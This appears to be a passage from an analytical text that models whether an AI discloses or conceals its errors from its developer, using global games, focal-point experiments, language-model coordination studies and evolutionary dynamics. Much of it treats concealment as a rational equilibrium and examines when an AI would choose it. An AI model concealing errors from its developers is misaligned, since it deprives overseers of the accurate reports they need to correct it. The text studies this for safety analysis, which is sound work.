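To turn the disclosure game into a global game, we subtract an amount t from the AI's payoff whenever it conceals and from the developer's payoff whenever it restricts. This amount might represent the AI's effort in hiding errors and the developer's effort in enforcing restrictions. A negative t raises these payoffs, and t = 0 gives the original game.

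| | Developer repairs | Developer restricts |
|---|---|---|
| AI discloses | 4, 4 | 0, 3 − t |
| AI conceals | 3 − t, 0 | 2 − t, 2 − t |

If the developer repairs with probability q, the AI gains 3q − 2 + t by disclosing. When t is below −1, this gain is negative even if repair is certain, so Conceal is dominant. When t is above 2, it is positive even if restriction is certain, so Disclose is dominant. The developer's payoffs have the same structure, so Restrict is dominant below −1 and Repair above 2. Between those values, Disclose/Repair and Conceal/Restrict are both strict equilibria, and players who know t exactly could play either one.

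Now suppose that t is equally likely to take any value from −4 to 5. Each player sees an estimate of t that is wrong by at most 0.1, and the two players' errors are independent. An AI with an estimate above 2 discloses regardless of what it expects the developer to do, and a developer with an estimate above 2 repairs.

If the AI's estimate is exactly 2, the developer's is as likely to be above 2 as below it, so the AI must think repair at least 50% likely. Disclosing therefore gains it at least 3 × 0.5 − 2 + 2, or 1.5. Since this is well above zero, disclosing must also be best for estimates slightly below 2. If the errors are spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, disclosing is best for any estimate down to about 1.86. By the same reasoning, repair is best for the developer over the same range. Each player can work this out about the other, which makes disclosure and repair the best actions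 down to 1.74, then 1.64, and so on.

The same reasoning also works upwards from the low end. An AI with an estimate of exactly −1 thinks repair is at most 50% likely and loses at least 1.5 by disclosing. Concealing is therefore best for estimates up to −0.86, and repeating the argument raises that limit to −0.74 and then −0.64.

Suppose elimination from above has established disclosure and repair for all estimates above k. An AI whose estimate is exactly k thinks repair is at least 50% likely, so it gains at least k − 0.5 by disclosing. Elimination can therefore continue down to 0.5. By the same calculation, elimination from below continues up to 0.5. An AI therefore discloses if its estimate is above 0.5 and conceals if its estimate is below 0.5. Risk dominance also switches from one equilibrium to the other at t = 0.5, because each action is then equally good against an opponent who is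 equally likely to take either of its own actions.

The original game has t = 0, so the AI conceals, even though an AI with an estimate near 0 knows that the cost is nowhere near −1, where concealing becomes dominant. In their paper on stag hunts, van Damme and Carlsson call this effect "remote influence" and trace it to the lack of common knowledge. The AI cannot rule out that the developer's estimate is a little lower than its own, or that the developer thinks the AI's estimate is lower still, and a long enough chain of such doubts reaches −1. Elimination takes 14 rounds to reach an estimate of 0 if errors are at most 0.1, and about 130 if they are at most 0.01.

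Players don't need these rounds to reach the right answer. Morris and Shin (2000) point out in *Global Games* that a player can act as if the other player were equally likely to take either action. In a larger symmetric game with two actions, the player should treat every possible number of cooperating opponents as equally likely. This is the belief attributed to slight payoff uncertainty in the earlier example of three AI systems. A system whose estimate is exactly at the cut-off can't tell whether its error is the lowest, the middle or the highest of the three, so it considers it equally likely that none, one or both of the others will disclose.

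The result depends on both extremes being possible. If everyone knows that t lies between −0.5 and 1.5, no action is ever dominant, so elimination never starts and both equilibria remain. The result is also weaker outside 2×2 games. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner proved in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* that a single outcome still survives with any number of players and actions if the game has strategic complements, but which outcome it is may depend on the exact distribution of the errors.

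### A cost of 0.5 and a cost of 2

| Cost t | Strict equilibria | AI discloses if it thinks repair is more likely than | Selected equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both | 67% | Conceal/Restrict |
| 0.4 | Both | 53% | Conceal/Restrict |
| 0.6 | Both | 47% | Disclose/Repair |
| 1.9 | Both | 3% | Disclose/Repair |
| 2.1 | Disclose/Repair only | Any belief | Disclose/Repair |

Removing the concealing equilibrium altogether requires a cost above 2, but a cost slightly above 0.5 is enough if one trusts the selection argument. Between these values, an AI at Conceal/Restrict still has an incentive to conceal. At t = 1, for example, it gains 1 by concealing. A safety case that relies on a cost of 0.6 therefore depends on which equilibrium is selected.

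The figure of 0.5 also depends on both players bearing the cost. If only the AI bears it, the product of the players' losses from deviating alone is 1 + t at Disclose/Repair and 2(2 − t) at Conceal/Restrict. These are equal at t = 1, so the cost has to be twice as high to change the selected equilibrium. Removing the concealing equilibrium still takes a cost of 2.

### A laboratory test

In *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004) compared how people act when they all see the payoffs and when each sees them with a private error. They modelled the game on speculative attacks on a currency, which succeed only if enough traders join in, but called the two actions A and B in the instructions.

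Each session had 15 participants, mostly economics and business students in Frankfurt or Barcelona. Action A paid a fixed amount T. Action B paid an amount Y if enough of the group chose it and nothing otherwise, so B was the risky, cooperative action, like disclosing. The number of people needed was 15(80 − Y)/Z, rounded up, so a higher Y raised B's potential payoff and made it easier to get. For example, when Z was 60 and Y was 44, B paid 44 if at least nine people chose it.

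The computer drew Y at random between 10 and 90. In sessions with public information, everyone saw Y. In sessions with private information, each participant saw a different number within 10 of Y. Participants made ten decisions in each of 16 rounds and learned the results after each round. T was 20 in half the rounds and 50 in the other half. In the lecture slides *Speculative Attacks and the Theory of Global Games*, Heinemann counts 29 sessions, 23 of which followed this standard design.

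When everyone sees Y, with T at 20 and Z at 60, everyone choosing A and everyone choosing B are both equilibria for any Y between 20 and 76. With private information there is only one equilibrium, in which participants switch from A to B at a particular signal, the cut-off. More than 90% of participants behaved as if they had a cut-off, whichever kind of information they had. The table compares the average cut-offs with the predictions. A lower cut-off means participants were more willing to take the risk of choosing B.

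| T and Z | Payoff dominance | Global game with tiny errors | Observed, public information | Predicted, private information | Observed, private information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 100 | 20 | 33.3 | 26.7 | 32.4 | 29.7 |
| 20 and 60 | 20 | 44.0 | 37.6 | 41.8 | 41.8 |
| 50 and 100 | 50 | 60.0 | 52.8 | 61.0 | 55.3 |
| 50 and 60 | 50 | 64.0 | 53.2 | 66.0 | 57.0 |

With private information, the theory was accurate when T was 20, but when T was 50, people took the risk at values of Y six to nine points lower than predicted. With public information, the average cut-off was always between the payoff-dominant and global-game predictions. Allowing for other differences between sessions, cut-offs were 3.6 points higher with private information than with public.

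The theory did better at predicting the direction of changes. Cut-offs rose when the safe action paid more and when success required more people. Payoff dominance predicts no response to the number of people required, because everyone choosing B is the better equilibrium whenever Y is above T. For the disclosure game, these results suggest that a cost below 2 can make disclosure more likely even though it leaves both equilibria in place, but they give less support to 0.5 as the exact point where behaviour changes.

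Participants probably didn't find their cut-offs by repeated elimination. *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2001), an earlier version of the study, cites experiments in which people reason through no more than three levels of beliefs about beliefs. Many of the study's own participants reported a simpler rule. They chose B whenever the number they saw exceeded T by some margin, such as 10 or 20, and adjusted the margin with experience. Participants didn't reach the predicted equilibrium in longer sessions either. In two sessions of 40 rounds with private information, T at 50 and Z at 60, the average cut-offs were 56.0 and 60.4, while the predicted cut-off was 66.0. Heinemann suggests that participants stayed away from the equilibrium because they all earned more that way.

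When information was public, the students behaved much as if they held a different belief, that each of the others would choose B with probability 2/3. Heinemann and colleagues chose this figure to fit the data, so it needs to be tested on new data. An AI that held the same belief about repair would be indifferent in the original disclosure game, and with any cost above zero it would disclose. But groups of 15 students may be a poor guide to a game between two players, and willingness to take the risk may also depend on the stakes. In two sessions with much larger payments, cut-offs were higher, which Heinemann attributes to risk aversion.

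### When public information restores both equilibria

The selection argument requires a player at the cut-off to think that the other player's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower than its own. This fails if the players also share a public estimate of the cost. An AI whose private estimate is lower than the public one expects the developer's private estimate to be higher than its own.

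Morris and Shin worked out how much public information the argument can tolerate. In their model, public and private estimates both have normally distributed errors, with standard deviation τ for the public estimate and σ for each private one. Their main example has the same incentives as the disclosure game with payoffs divided by 3. In the disclosure game's units, their condition for a single outcome, whatever the public estimate turns out to be, is

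(9σ²/τ⁴) × (σ² + τ²)/(σ² + 2τ²) ≤ 2π.

If σ is 0.1, multiple equilibria return for public estimates close to 0.5 unless τ is at least about 0.3. If the public estimate is 0, as in the original game, they return once τ falls to about 0.2. Public information can therefore undo the selection even when it is only half as accurate as each player's private information.

Making the private estimates ten times more accurate, by cutting σ from 0.1 to 0.01, lowers the smallest τ that guarantees a single outcome only from about 0.3 to about 0.092. At that point the public estimate is still nine times less accurate than the private ones. *Public information, private information, and the multiplicity of equilibria in coordination games* (Hellwig, 2002) shows that, as both kinds of signal become more and more precise, all the equilibria of the game with common knowledge return if the variance of the public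 signal falls at more than half the rate of the private variance.

Publishing the exact penalty for concealment and restriction, in the hope of changing an AI's behaviour, makes that penalty common knowledge, or nearly so. This removes the theoretical reason to expect a switch at 0.5. The same applies to rules and payoffs that both players can read in a shared document.

One reply is that the objection limits the theory without refuting it, because a single outcome survives whenever the private information is precise enough relative to the public information. Another is that public information did not make behaviour less predictable in the laboratory, even though it allows multiple equilibria. Cut-offs differed between comparable sessions by about as much with public information as with private information. Groups with public information usually settled within a few rounds on a common cut-off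 that favoured the risky action. Publishing the cost may therefore help people reach the better equilibrium, even though it weakens the argument that they must. Whether an AI and its developer would respond in the same way is an open question.

Some conclusions can also hold when multiple equilibria return. *Selection-free predictions in global games with endogenous information and multiple equilibria* examines games in which a policymaker's choices reveal information to the other players. It derives probabilistic predictions that hold in every equilibrium but could not be made for the same games under common knowledge.

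### When a different uncertainty selects a different equilibrium

Besides private errors about a shared cost, Van Damme and Carlsson consider hunters who each have a small, independent chance of meeting a hare. In the disclosure game, the AI might similarly have a private reason always to conceal, and the developer might independently have one always to restrict, each with a small probability. An AI with ordinary payoffs that expected an ordinary developer to repair would still disclose, as long as it thought the chance of facing a developer who always restricts was below 1/3. Both equilibria therefore survive. Van Damme and Carlsson conclude that the choice between the two models depends on the situation. A shared cost is more plausible when both players are responding to the same market or regulator, and independent shocks are more plausible when the doubts concern one system's training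 or one developer's internal politics.

Weinstein and Yildiz raise a broader objection in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (2007). They show that a suitable small change in beliefs can select any rationalizable action. One of their examples adapts Ariel Rubinstein's 1989 "e-mail game." In terms of the disclosure game, the cost is equally likely to be 0.2 or 2.6, and only the AI sees which. If it is 0.2, the AI's computer automatically notifies the developer's, and the two computers then automatically confirm each message they receive. Each message has a 50% chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange.

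If the cost is 2.6, the AI discloses, because disclosure is dominant. A developer who has received no message thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the cost is 2.6, so it repairs. If an AI knows the cost is 0.2 but has received no confirmation, either its message or the reply was lost. There is a 2/3 chance that it was the message, in which case the developer repairs. The AI therefore thinks repair is at least 2/3 likely, and it needs only 60% to disclose. The same reasoning applies after any number of messages. After 20 messages, both players know that the cost is 0.2, know that the other knows, and so on through many levels, but disclosure and repair are still their only rationalizable actions.

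But at a cost of 0.2, the risk-dominant equilibrium is Conceal/Restrict, and van Damme and Carlsson's kind of uncertainty would select it. The e-mail argument would also select Conceal/Restrict if the alternative cost were −2.2 instead of 2.6. An analyst who could observe only the first ten levels of the players' beliefs could not tell these cases apart.

Weinstein and Yildiz prove that this is possible in any game with finitely many players and actions, provided each action is dominant for some possible payoffs. They conclude that a prediction is robust to small mistakes about the players' beliefs only if it holds for every rationalizable strategy. Both of the AI's actions are rationalizable in the original disclosure game, so by this standard neither "the AI will conceal" nor "the AI will disclose" is robust, whichever selection rule produced it.

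The two main replies both dispute what counts as a small change. Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris require the probabilities to be close before anyone receives any information. The e-mail example fails this test because the cost of 0.2 that the analyst has in mind had only a 50% chance of occurring. Weinstein and Yildiz acknowledge that under this standard, small changes can select the risk-dominant outcome in this game but not the other one. They answer that many real situations have no earlier stage at which the players shared a set of probabilities. An AI and a developer who have both seen the record of many similar deployments come close to having such a stage. A new kind of system may have no such record, which makes the objection harder to dismiss.

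The other reply is Penta's (2013) argument that in many settings it is unnecessarily demanding to require every action to be dominant for some possible payoffs, because this abandons all common knowledge about payoffs. If both players know that the cost could never exceed 2, for example, the elimination cannot begin in the version of the e-mail game that selects disclosure. But this reply also limits van Damme and Carlsson's result, since their elimination from above also starts from the possibility of a cost above 2. Without that possibility, elimination from below would still select concealment for estimates under 0.5, but both equilibria would remain for estimates above 0.5.

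## Focal points

Payoff dominance, risk dominance and global games all select an equilibrium from the payoffs and what the players know about them. None of these methods helps when the equilibria have identical payoffs, yet people often coordinate well in such games. Suppose two people must each say heads or tails without communicating, and both win a prize if they say the same thing. Both matching outcomes are strict equilibria, and two people choosing at random would match only half the time. The economist Thomas Schelling put this problem to 42 people in an informal experiment reported in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), and 36 of them said heads.

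Schelling called such an outcome a focal point, an equilibrium that players expect each other to choose because it stands out. Another of his problems asked people to meet someone in New York without agreeing on a time or place beforehand. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. His respondents came from New Haven, Connecticut, whose trains to New York arrive at Grand Central. People from elsewhere might have favoured another spot, which would have worked just as well if they had all chosen it.

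Payoffs can't explain the preference for heads, as a definition from *Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) helps to show. Two descriptions of a game are payoff-equivalent if their actions correspond one to one and every combination of actions keeps its payoffs. Swapping the names "heads" and "tails" gives a payoff-equivalent description with the same payoff table. A rule that uses only the table must therefore treat heads and tails alike, and the only equilibrium that does so has both players choosing at random.

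The disclosure game is less symmetrical. Disclose/Repair might stand out because both players do better there than at Conceal/Restrict, but the names of the actions could also matter. Renaming the AI's policies "A" and "B" would leave every payoff, belief threshold and equilibrium unchanged, yet an AI trained to value honesty might choose differently without the word "conceal".

### The coordination index

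Experimenters often measure agreement with the coordination index, which is the probability that two people drawn at random from a group chose the same option. If n people answer and mⱼ of them choose option j, the index is the sum of mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) over all the options, divided by n(n − 1). For Schelling's coin problem it is

(36 × 35 + 6 × 5) / (42 × 41) = 1290/1722,

or about 0.75. The normalised index multiplies this by the number of options, which gives 1.5. A group that chooses at random scores about 1 on the normalised index, and a group in complete agreement scores the number of options.

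Two groups can both score high even if members of one would not match members of the other. If every person chose Saturday from a list of five options and every language model chose Friday, both groups would score the maximum of 5, but a person paired with a model would never match.

### Picking, guessing and coordinating

Schelling had no comparison group, so his respondents may have just liked saying heads. In *The Nature of Salience*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) asked one group ("pickers") to answer questions however they liked and another ("coordinators") to try to match a partner. On the coin question, 76% of pickers and 87% of coordinators chose heads, so much of Schelling's result could have come from ordinary preference. The groups differed more on other questions. When asked to name any year, no more than 8% of pickers gave the same one, while 61% of coordinators named the current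 year. Pickers chose blue most often when asked for a colour, but coordinators mostly chose red.

There are two main explanations of how people coordinate on focal points. According to cognitive hierarchy theory, someone who reasons one step ahead chooses whatever they expect a partner to pick without thinking, someone who reasons two steps ahead responds to a one-step reasoner, and so on. According to the theory of team reasoning, each player asks "what should we do?", looks for a rule that would work well if both followed it, and does their own part.

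The colour question can't distinguish between the theories. Coordinators may have chosen red because they wrongly believed that most people pick red, which would fit cognitive hierarchy theory. To find out, an experimenter has to ask people what they think others will choose.

Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, tested two explanations of how people coordinate in experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Some participants picked an option, others guessed what a randomly chosen partner would pick, and others tried to coordinate with a partner. If coordination depends only on beliefs about what others would pick, coordinators should choose much as guessers do. Team reasoners might instead choose an option because it is the odd one out, even if nobody favours it or expects anyone else to.

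The evidence favoured team reasoning in the Amsterdam experiment and cognitive hierarchy theory in the Nottingham one. In Amsterdam, the normalised index was 1.12 for picking, 1.27 for guessing and 1.85 for coordinating, so coordinators used something that guessers did not. In Nottingham, the scores were 1.20, 1.98 and 2.18, so guessing accounted for most of the improvement over picking. Bardsley and colleagues concluded that how people reason depends on the context. An analyst therefore can't assume that players will find the rule that is best for them as a pair.

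Payoffs can also discourage team reasoning. Suppose two players must choose the same slice of a pie to earn anything, and the slices have no labels. Two slices pay each player 10 and the third pays each 9. Players can't tell the two better slices apart, so a pair that aims for them matches half the time and averages 5 each. If both choose the third slice, each is sure of 9, so a team reasoner chooses it. A player who expects the other to choose a slice with the highest payoff will choose one of the 10s.

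Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, tested games of this general kind, with two equivalent equilibria and a third that is best for a team. They found that people were less likely to use team reasoning when both of the equivalent equilibria gave everyone a higher payoff than the third, as in this example, and more likely to use it when the third divided the payoffs more equally than the others.

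### Small conflicts of interest

Most of these experiments paid both players the same amount for matching. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) studied games in which the players have slightly different preferences. In one game, each player chose X or Y, and they earned money only if their choices matched. When each player got $5 for matching, about three-quarters of players chose X, the label that stood out. In the other versions, Player 2 earned more if both chose X, and Player 1 earned more if both chose Y.

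| Payoffs at X/X | Payoffs at Y/Y | Player 1s choosing X | Player 2s choosing X | Chance that a random pair matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5, $5 | $5, $5 | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| $5, $5.10 | $5.10, $5 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
| $5, $6 | $6, $5 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| $5, $10 | $10, $5 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

A difference of ten cents was enough to push coordination below the 50% that random choice would give. With that difference, most players chose the option that favoured the other player, while with larger differences most chose the one that favoured themselves.

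Crawford and colleagues explain this with a level-k model, a close relative of cognitive hierarchy theory, in which players respond to a partner they expect to lean slightly towards the option that pays that partner more. Player 1 should choose X if Player 2 is more than 50.5% likely to choose it when the payoff difference is ten cents, 54.5% when it is $1 and 66.7% when it is $5. A Player 1 who thinks Player 2 is 52% likely to choose X should therefore choose X when the difference is ten cents but not when it is $1.

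Schelling had found labels more robust. In his version of the coin problem with unequal payoffs, A got $3 and B got $2 if both said heads, and the payoffs were reversed if both said tails. Sixteen of 22 As and 15 of 22 Bs chose heads, so a random pair would have matched 58% of the time, which is better than chance but well below the 75% he found with equal payoffs. The sample was small.

Raising the stakes doesn't seem to remove the problem. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that larger payoffs made people more likely to coordinate on the salient label in symmetric games, but not in asymmetric ones, where the players prefer different equilibria. This counts against using a focal point to predict how two AIs would divide a resource if each could demand 40% or 60% of it. Focal points are better suited to the original disclosure game, because both players prefer the same equilibrium.

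### What stands out to language models

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 language models the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions, 14 from each city. They ran each question 90 times, 30 in each of three random orderings of the options. Their main comparison combines the answers of seven open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families. This mixed group agreed more than people did when picking. It did about as well as people in Amsterdam, but people were clearly better at guessing and coordinating in Nottingham.

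Models from the same family agree more with each other. The table gives the normalised index for people and for the larger Llama and Qwen models, first with the ordinary instructions and then with a "culture" prompt.

| Task | People | Llama | Llama, culture prompt | Qwen | Qwen, culture prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam: pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 2.34 | 1.77 | 2.98 |
| Amsterdam: guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 2.58 | 1.82 | 3.00 |
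| Amsterdam: coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 2.59 | 1.92 | 2.80 |
| Nottingham: pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 2.48 | 1.99 | 2.47 |
| Nottingham: guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.47 | 2.11 | 2.58 |
| Nottingham: coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.66 | 2.14 | 2.31 |

With ordinary instructions, the models coordinate about as well as people, or better. But in Nottingham the human score rises by almost 1 from picking to coordinating, while Llama's rises by 0.29 and Qwen's by 0.15. The models seem to agree mostly because they are alike, and much less because they predict what a partner would do.

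The models' choices differed from people's on individual questions. Among Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people trying to coordinate favoured Florida, while the models tended to choose whichever option came first. From a list of prizes, people chose money and models most often chose chocolate. From a list of years containing 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. This works as a focal point if both players check for primes, but few people would do so.

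Aharon and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of the two GPT-oss models and found that more reasoning did not consistently help and sometimes hurt. The larger model often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option, even though the order was random. The lack of consistent improvement makes sense if the difficulty is a lack of shared cues, because thinking longer about a list doesn't reveal which feature of it a partner has noticed.

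The culture prompt told the model it was from Nottingham or Amsterdam and should choose what it and its partner would like as people from that place. This raised every score in the table and made the combined group of models match or surpass people. On a question about times of the week, the models had split between two answers, but with the culture prompt they nearly always chose Saturday night, as people did. The prompt did not help on the question about states, and it could lead a model to reason too elaborately. With high reasoning effort, the larger GPT-oss model often chose 1978 from the list of years because Nottingham Forest won the football league that year.

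The ordinary instructions described the partner as another language model, while the culture prompt described it as a human from the same city, so the improvement could come from the cultural cue, the change of partner, or both.

The most relevant result for an AI and a human developer comes from mixed groups. When Aharon and colleagues combined people's answers with GPT-oss-120B's, the normalised index for coordinating in Nottingham was 0.87 lower than for people alone, which would put it at about 1.3. Pairs of people and pairs of runs of the same model raise that average. If half the answers came from each, a person paired with the model would have matched it at best about as often as two random choosers match each other. The culture prompt reduced the drop to 0.49.

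*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra et al., 2026) found that different models can also fail to coordinate with each other. In one of its games, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Alice can signal for free by turning a light on or leaving it off, or she can pay 5 to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. The pair gets 10 for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Removing the wall guarantees a net 5, so signalling has a higher expected payoff only if Alice is more than 75% sure that Bob will interpret the light as she intends.

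Nothing in the game links the light to either animal, but Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" to mean cat, while GPT-5.2, playing Bob, said the natural convention was that "on" means dog. Pairs of different models scored well below the guaranteed 5. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy didn't help either. After being told this, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in only about 5% of cases, down from about 75%. In all the other cases it turned the light on, whichever animal it saw. Newer models did not do consistently better. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

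Hayler and colleagues also tested relabelling by replacing "light on" and "light off" with "red light" and "blue light", and separately by translating the game into German. Neither change affects the payoffs, but both changed how models played. With coloured lights, GPT models removed the wall more often and two smaller models removed it less often. In another game, the words suggested one solution and the structure suggested another, and agents chose inconsistently between them. So adding a meaningful label can make coordination worse if it competes with a cue the players already had.

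Copies of one model do much better in some tasks. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026) had copies of a model share out goals on a grid map. After exchanging rankings of the goals, agents that wanted the same one each independently nominated a winner. Copies of five of the seven models agreed on the first attempt in more than 90% of conflicts, and those of the two Gemma 4 models did so in 96.6% and 99.0%. The map and the rankings give the agents a reason to prefer one winner, whereas the light in the other game could mean either animal.

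### Checking a prediction that relies on a focal point

After the fact, an analyst can nearly always find something special about the equilibrium that occurred. Florida is famous, Ontario is the only Canadian option and Colorado comes first in the alphabet. A claim that an AI has an incentive to disclose because Disclose/Repair is focal therefore needs some discipline:

1. Name the cue before looking at the choices.
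2. Show that both players see the cue, and that each has reason to think the other will act on it.
3. Change the names and order of the actions while keeping the payoffs and the cue, and see whether the prediction still holds.

Suppose an AI has disclosed its errors in each of 30 reporting periods and the developer has repaired them every time. The developer then replaces the AI with a new model that has the same payoffs. Using precedent as the cue, an analyst predicts that the developer and the new model will also play Disclose/Repair.

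The developer has the records, but the new model may not. Unless the records are in its training data or its instructions, it has no precedent to follow. It also needs to expect the developer to follow the same precedent, which is doubtful if the staff who made the earlier decisions have left. The developer and the model may also disagree about what the precedent covers. If all the earlier errors were minor, it may be unclear whether the developer would also repair a system that reported a serious one.

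The cue also has to be strong enough to change a player's best action. In the coin problem, a player should say heads if the other is even slightly more likely to say heads than tails. In the disclosure game, the AI should disclose only if it thinks repair is more than 2/3 likely, so a precedent that made it 60% confident would not be enough.

The relabelling test requires more than one change, because a model can respond to names, positions or both. In *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), Gemma 4 31B chose the first-listed action in 78.4% of its immediate answers, although each action came first equally often. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning showed no such preference for position, but chose actions labelled Z much more often than those labelled W. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) therefore tests order and names separately. Renaming the options does not reveal that a model always takes the first one, but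 reversing them does, although a model that always chooses the same action name will pass the reversal test.

Renaming the actions in a game is especially important when their names carry moral meaning. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in a prisoner's dilemma, the larger models cooperated nearly every time when the actions were called "Cooperate" and "Defect". When the experimenters renamed them "Circle" and "Square", all four models mixed the two actions erratically. "Disclose" and "conceal" carry just as much moral meaning. An AI that discloses only when it sees those words may not disclose in deployment, where no one labels its options that way.

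Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues propose a robustness score for such tests. It is 1 when a model chooses each action equally often under every payoff-equivalent description, and 0 when its choices under two of them don't overlap. The score is useful for comparing models, but it can be high even when a change in wording matters. Suppose the AI discloses in 90% of runs with the original names and in 60% with neutral ones. Its robustness by their formula is about 0.91, but the developer should repair only if disclosure is more than 2/3 likely, so changing the names reverses the developer's best response. An analyst should therefore report the two rates and the threshold along with the score.

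An AI can also get a perfect score by ignoring the game. To check that it is following precedent, the analyst should change the record too, for instance to 30 periods of concealment and restriction with the same payoffs. If the AI now conceals, precedent was guiding its choice. If it still discloses, something else, perhaps its training, must explain its behaviour, and the focal-point explanation is wrong even though it predicted the right action.

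## Selection by adaptation and evolution in populations

Focal points work only if players think about what others will notice. Evolutionary game theory assumes much less reasoning. It studies populations whose members copy strategies that have done well, or respond to what others did last time, to find where that process ends. With AI systems the copying can be literal, because operators duplicate the systems that perform well and retire the rest.

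### Where a population ends depends on where it starts

Suppose the AI systems in a single population check each other's work in pairs. Each system sometimes makes errors and sometimes responds to them, and it has one policy for both roles, either disclose and repair or conceal and restrict. The disclosure game's payoff table still applies because the payoffs are the same in both roles. If a share x of the systems disclose, the average payoff is 4x for a discloser and 3x + 2(1 − x) = x + 2 for a concealer.

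The replicator equation is the standard model of this kind of copying. It makes the share of each policy grow at a rate equal to that policy's payoff minus the population's average payoff. For disclosure this works out as

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(3x − 2).

The last factor is the gain from disclosing, the earlier 3q − 2. Disclosure spreads if more than 2/3 of the systems already disclose, and dies out if fewer do. A population that starts at 70% ends with every system disclosing, and one that starts at 60% ends with none. Earlier, 2/3 was a threshold for beliefs, which an analyst could only guess at from outside. Here it separates two basins of attraction, and an analyst can tell which one the population is in by counting the systems that disclose.

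AIs and developers are really separate populations. Let x be the share of AIs that disclose and y the share of developers that repair. Each side's gain now depends on the other side's share:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(3y − 2)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(3x − 2)

When both shares are above 2/3, both rise, and when both are below, both fall. When only one is above, the shares move in opposite directions, and the outcome depends on which of them crosses 2/3 first. To find the boundary, divide one equation by the other and collect the terms:

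(3x − 2)/(x(1 − x)) dx = (3y − 2)/(y(1 − y)) dy.

Integrating both sides shows that the ratio of x²(1 − x) to y²(1 − y) stays constant along any path. The paths that separate the two basins run into the mixed equilibrium, where x and y are both 2/3 and the ratio is 1. On these paths x²(1 − x) = y²(1 − y), which rearranges to

(x − y)(x + y) = (x − y)(x² + xy + y²).

One solution is x = y, which describes the paths leading away from the mixed equilibrium. Dividing by x − y gives the other, which is the boundary:

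x² + xy + y² = x + y.

Populations that start above this curve end at Disclose/Repair. The area above it is about 0.26, so if every combination of starting shares is equally likely, about 26% of starting points lead to disclosure, compared with a third in the single population.

The curve is more useful than the percentage when the starting shares are known. If half the AIs initially disclose, 81% of developers must initially repair for disclosure to prevail. If 90% of AIs disclose, 35% of developers are enough. Early trends can mislead. If 90% of AIs disclose and 40% of developers repair at the start, disclosure first falls to about 81%, because most developers are still restricting, and recovers only once enough of them have switched to repair.

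The 26% figure also depends on both populations adapting at the same speed. If the AIs adapted so fast that they all switched before the developers reacted, only the developers' starting share would matter, and a third of starting points would lead to disclosure.

### Rare mistakes and the long run

Under the replicator equation, a population that reaches an equilibrium stays there. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, added random mistakes, or "mutations", to an adaptation process and found that these mistakes drastically reduce the set of equilibria that can last.

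Suppose 30 systems form a single population and each deals with all the others. Every day, each system chooses its best response to what the others did the day before, except that with a small probability ε it does the opposite. If all 30 disclose and ten conceal by mistake on the same day, each remaining discloser sees 19 of the 29 others disclosing. That is just under the 2/3 needed to make disclosure the best response, so disclosure collapses. If all 30 conceal, it takes about 20 simultaneous mistakes to bring disclosure back.

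The probability of ten mistakes on one day is of order ε¹⁰, and that of twenty is of order ε²⁰. If mistakes become ten times rarer, disclosure therefore collapses about 10¹⁰ times less often, and concealment about 10²⁰ times less often. As ε approaches zero, the population spends nearly all its time concealing. Theorists call a state with this property stochastically stable.

Conceal/Restrict is also the risk-dominant equilibrium. The belief threshold for disclosure is 2/3, so in a single population, mistakes by about a third of the members are enough to undo it. Whenever the threshold for an action is above one half, the equilibrium with that action is easier to undo, and the other equilibrium passes the 50:50 test for risk dominance.

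Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, reached the same conclusion for players who have separate roles and know only part of the history. An AI in such a model might sample ten past decisions by developers and choose its best response to them. If everyone has been disclosing and repairing, four mistaken restrictions in the sample are enough to make the AI conceal, whereas it takes seven mistaken repairs to make it disclose if everyone has been concealing and restricting.

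The general case explains why van Damme's test for risk dominance adds up the two players' thresholds, a for the AI and d for the developer. Mistakes undo Disclose/Repair when they fill a share 1 − a of the AI's sample or 1 − d of the developer's, whichever is smaller. They undo Conceal/Restrict when they fill a share a of the AI's sample or d of the developer's, whichever is smaller. Disclose/Repair is therefore harder to undo exactly when a + d is less than 1, which is also when it is risk-dominant. In the version where the developer gets 9 from Disclose/Repair, the thresholds are 2/3 and 1/4, which sum to less than 1. Disclosure then lasts, because developers start repairing once slightly more than a quarter of the systems they look at have disclosed by mistake.

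### A third action can reverse the prediction

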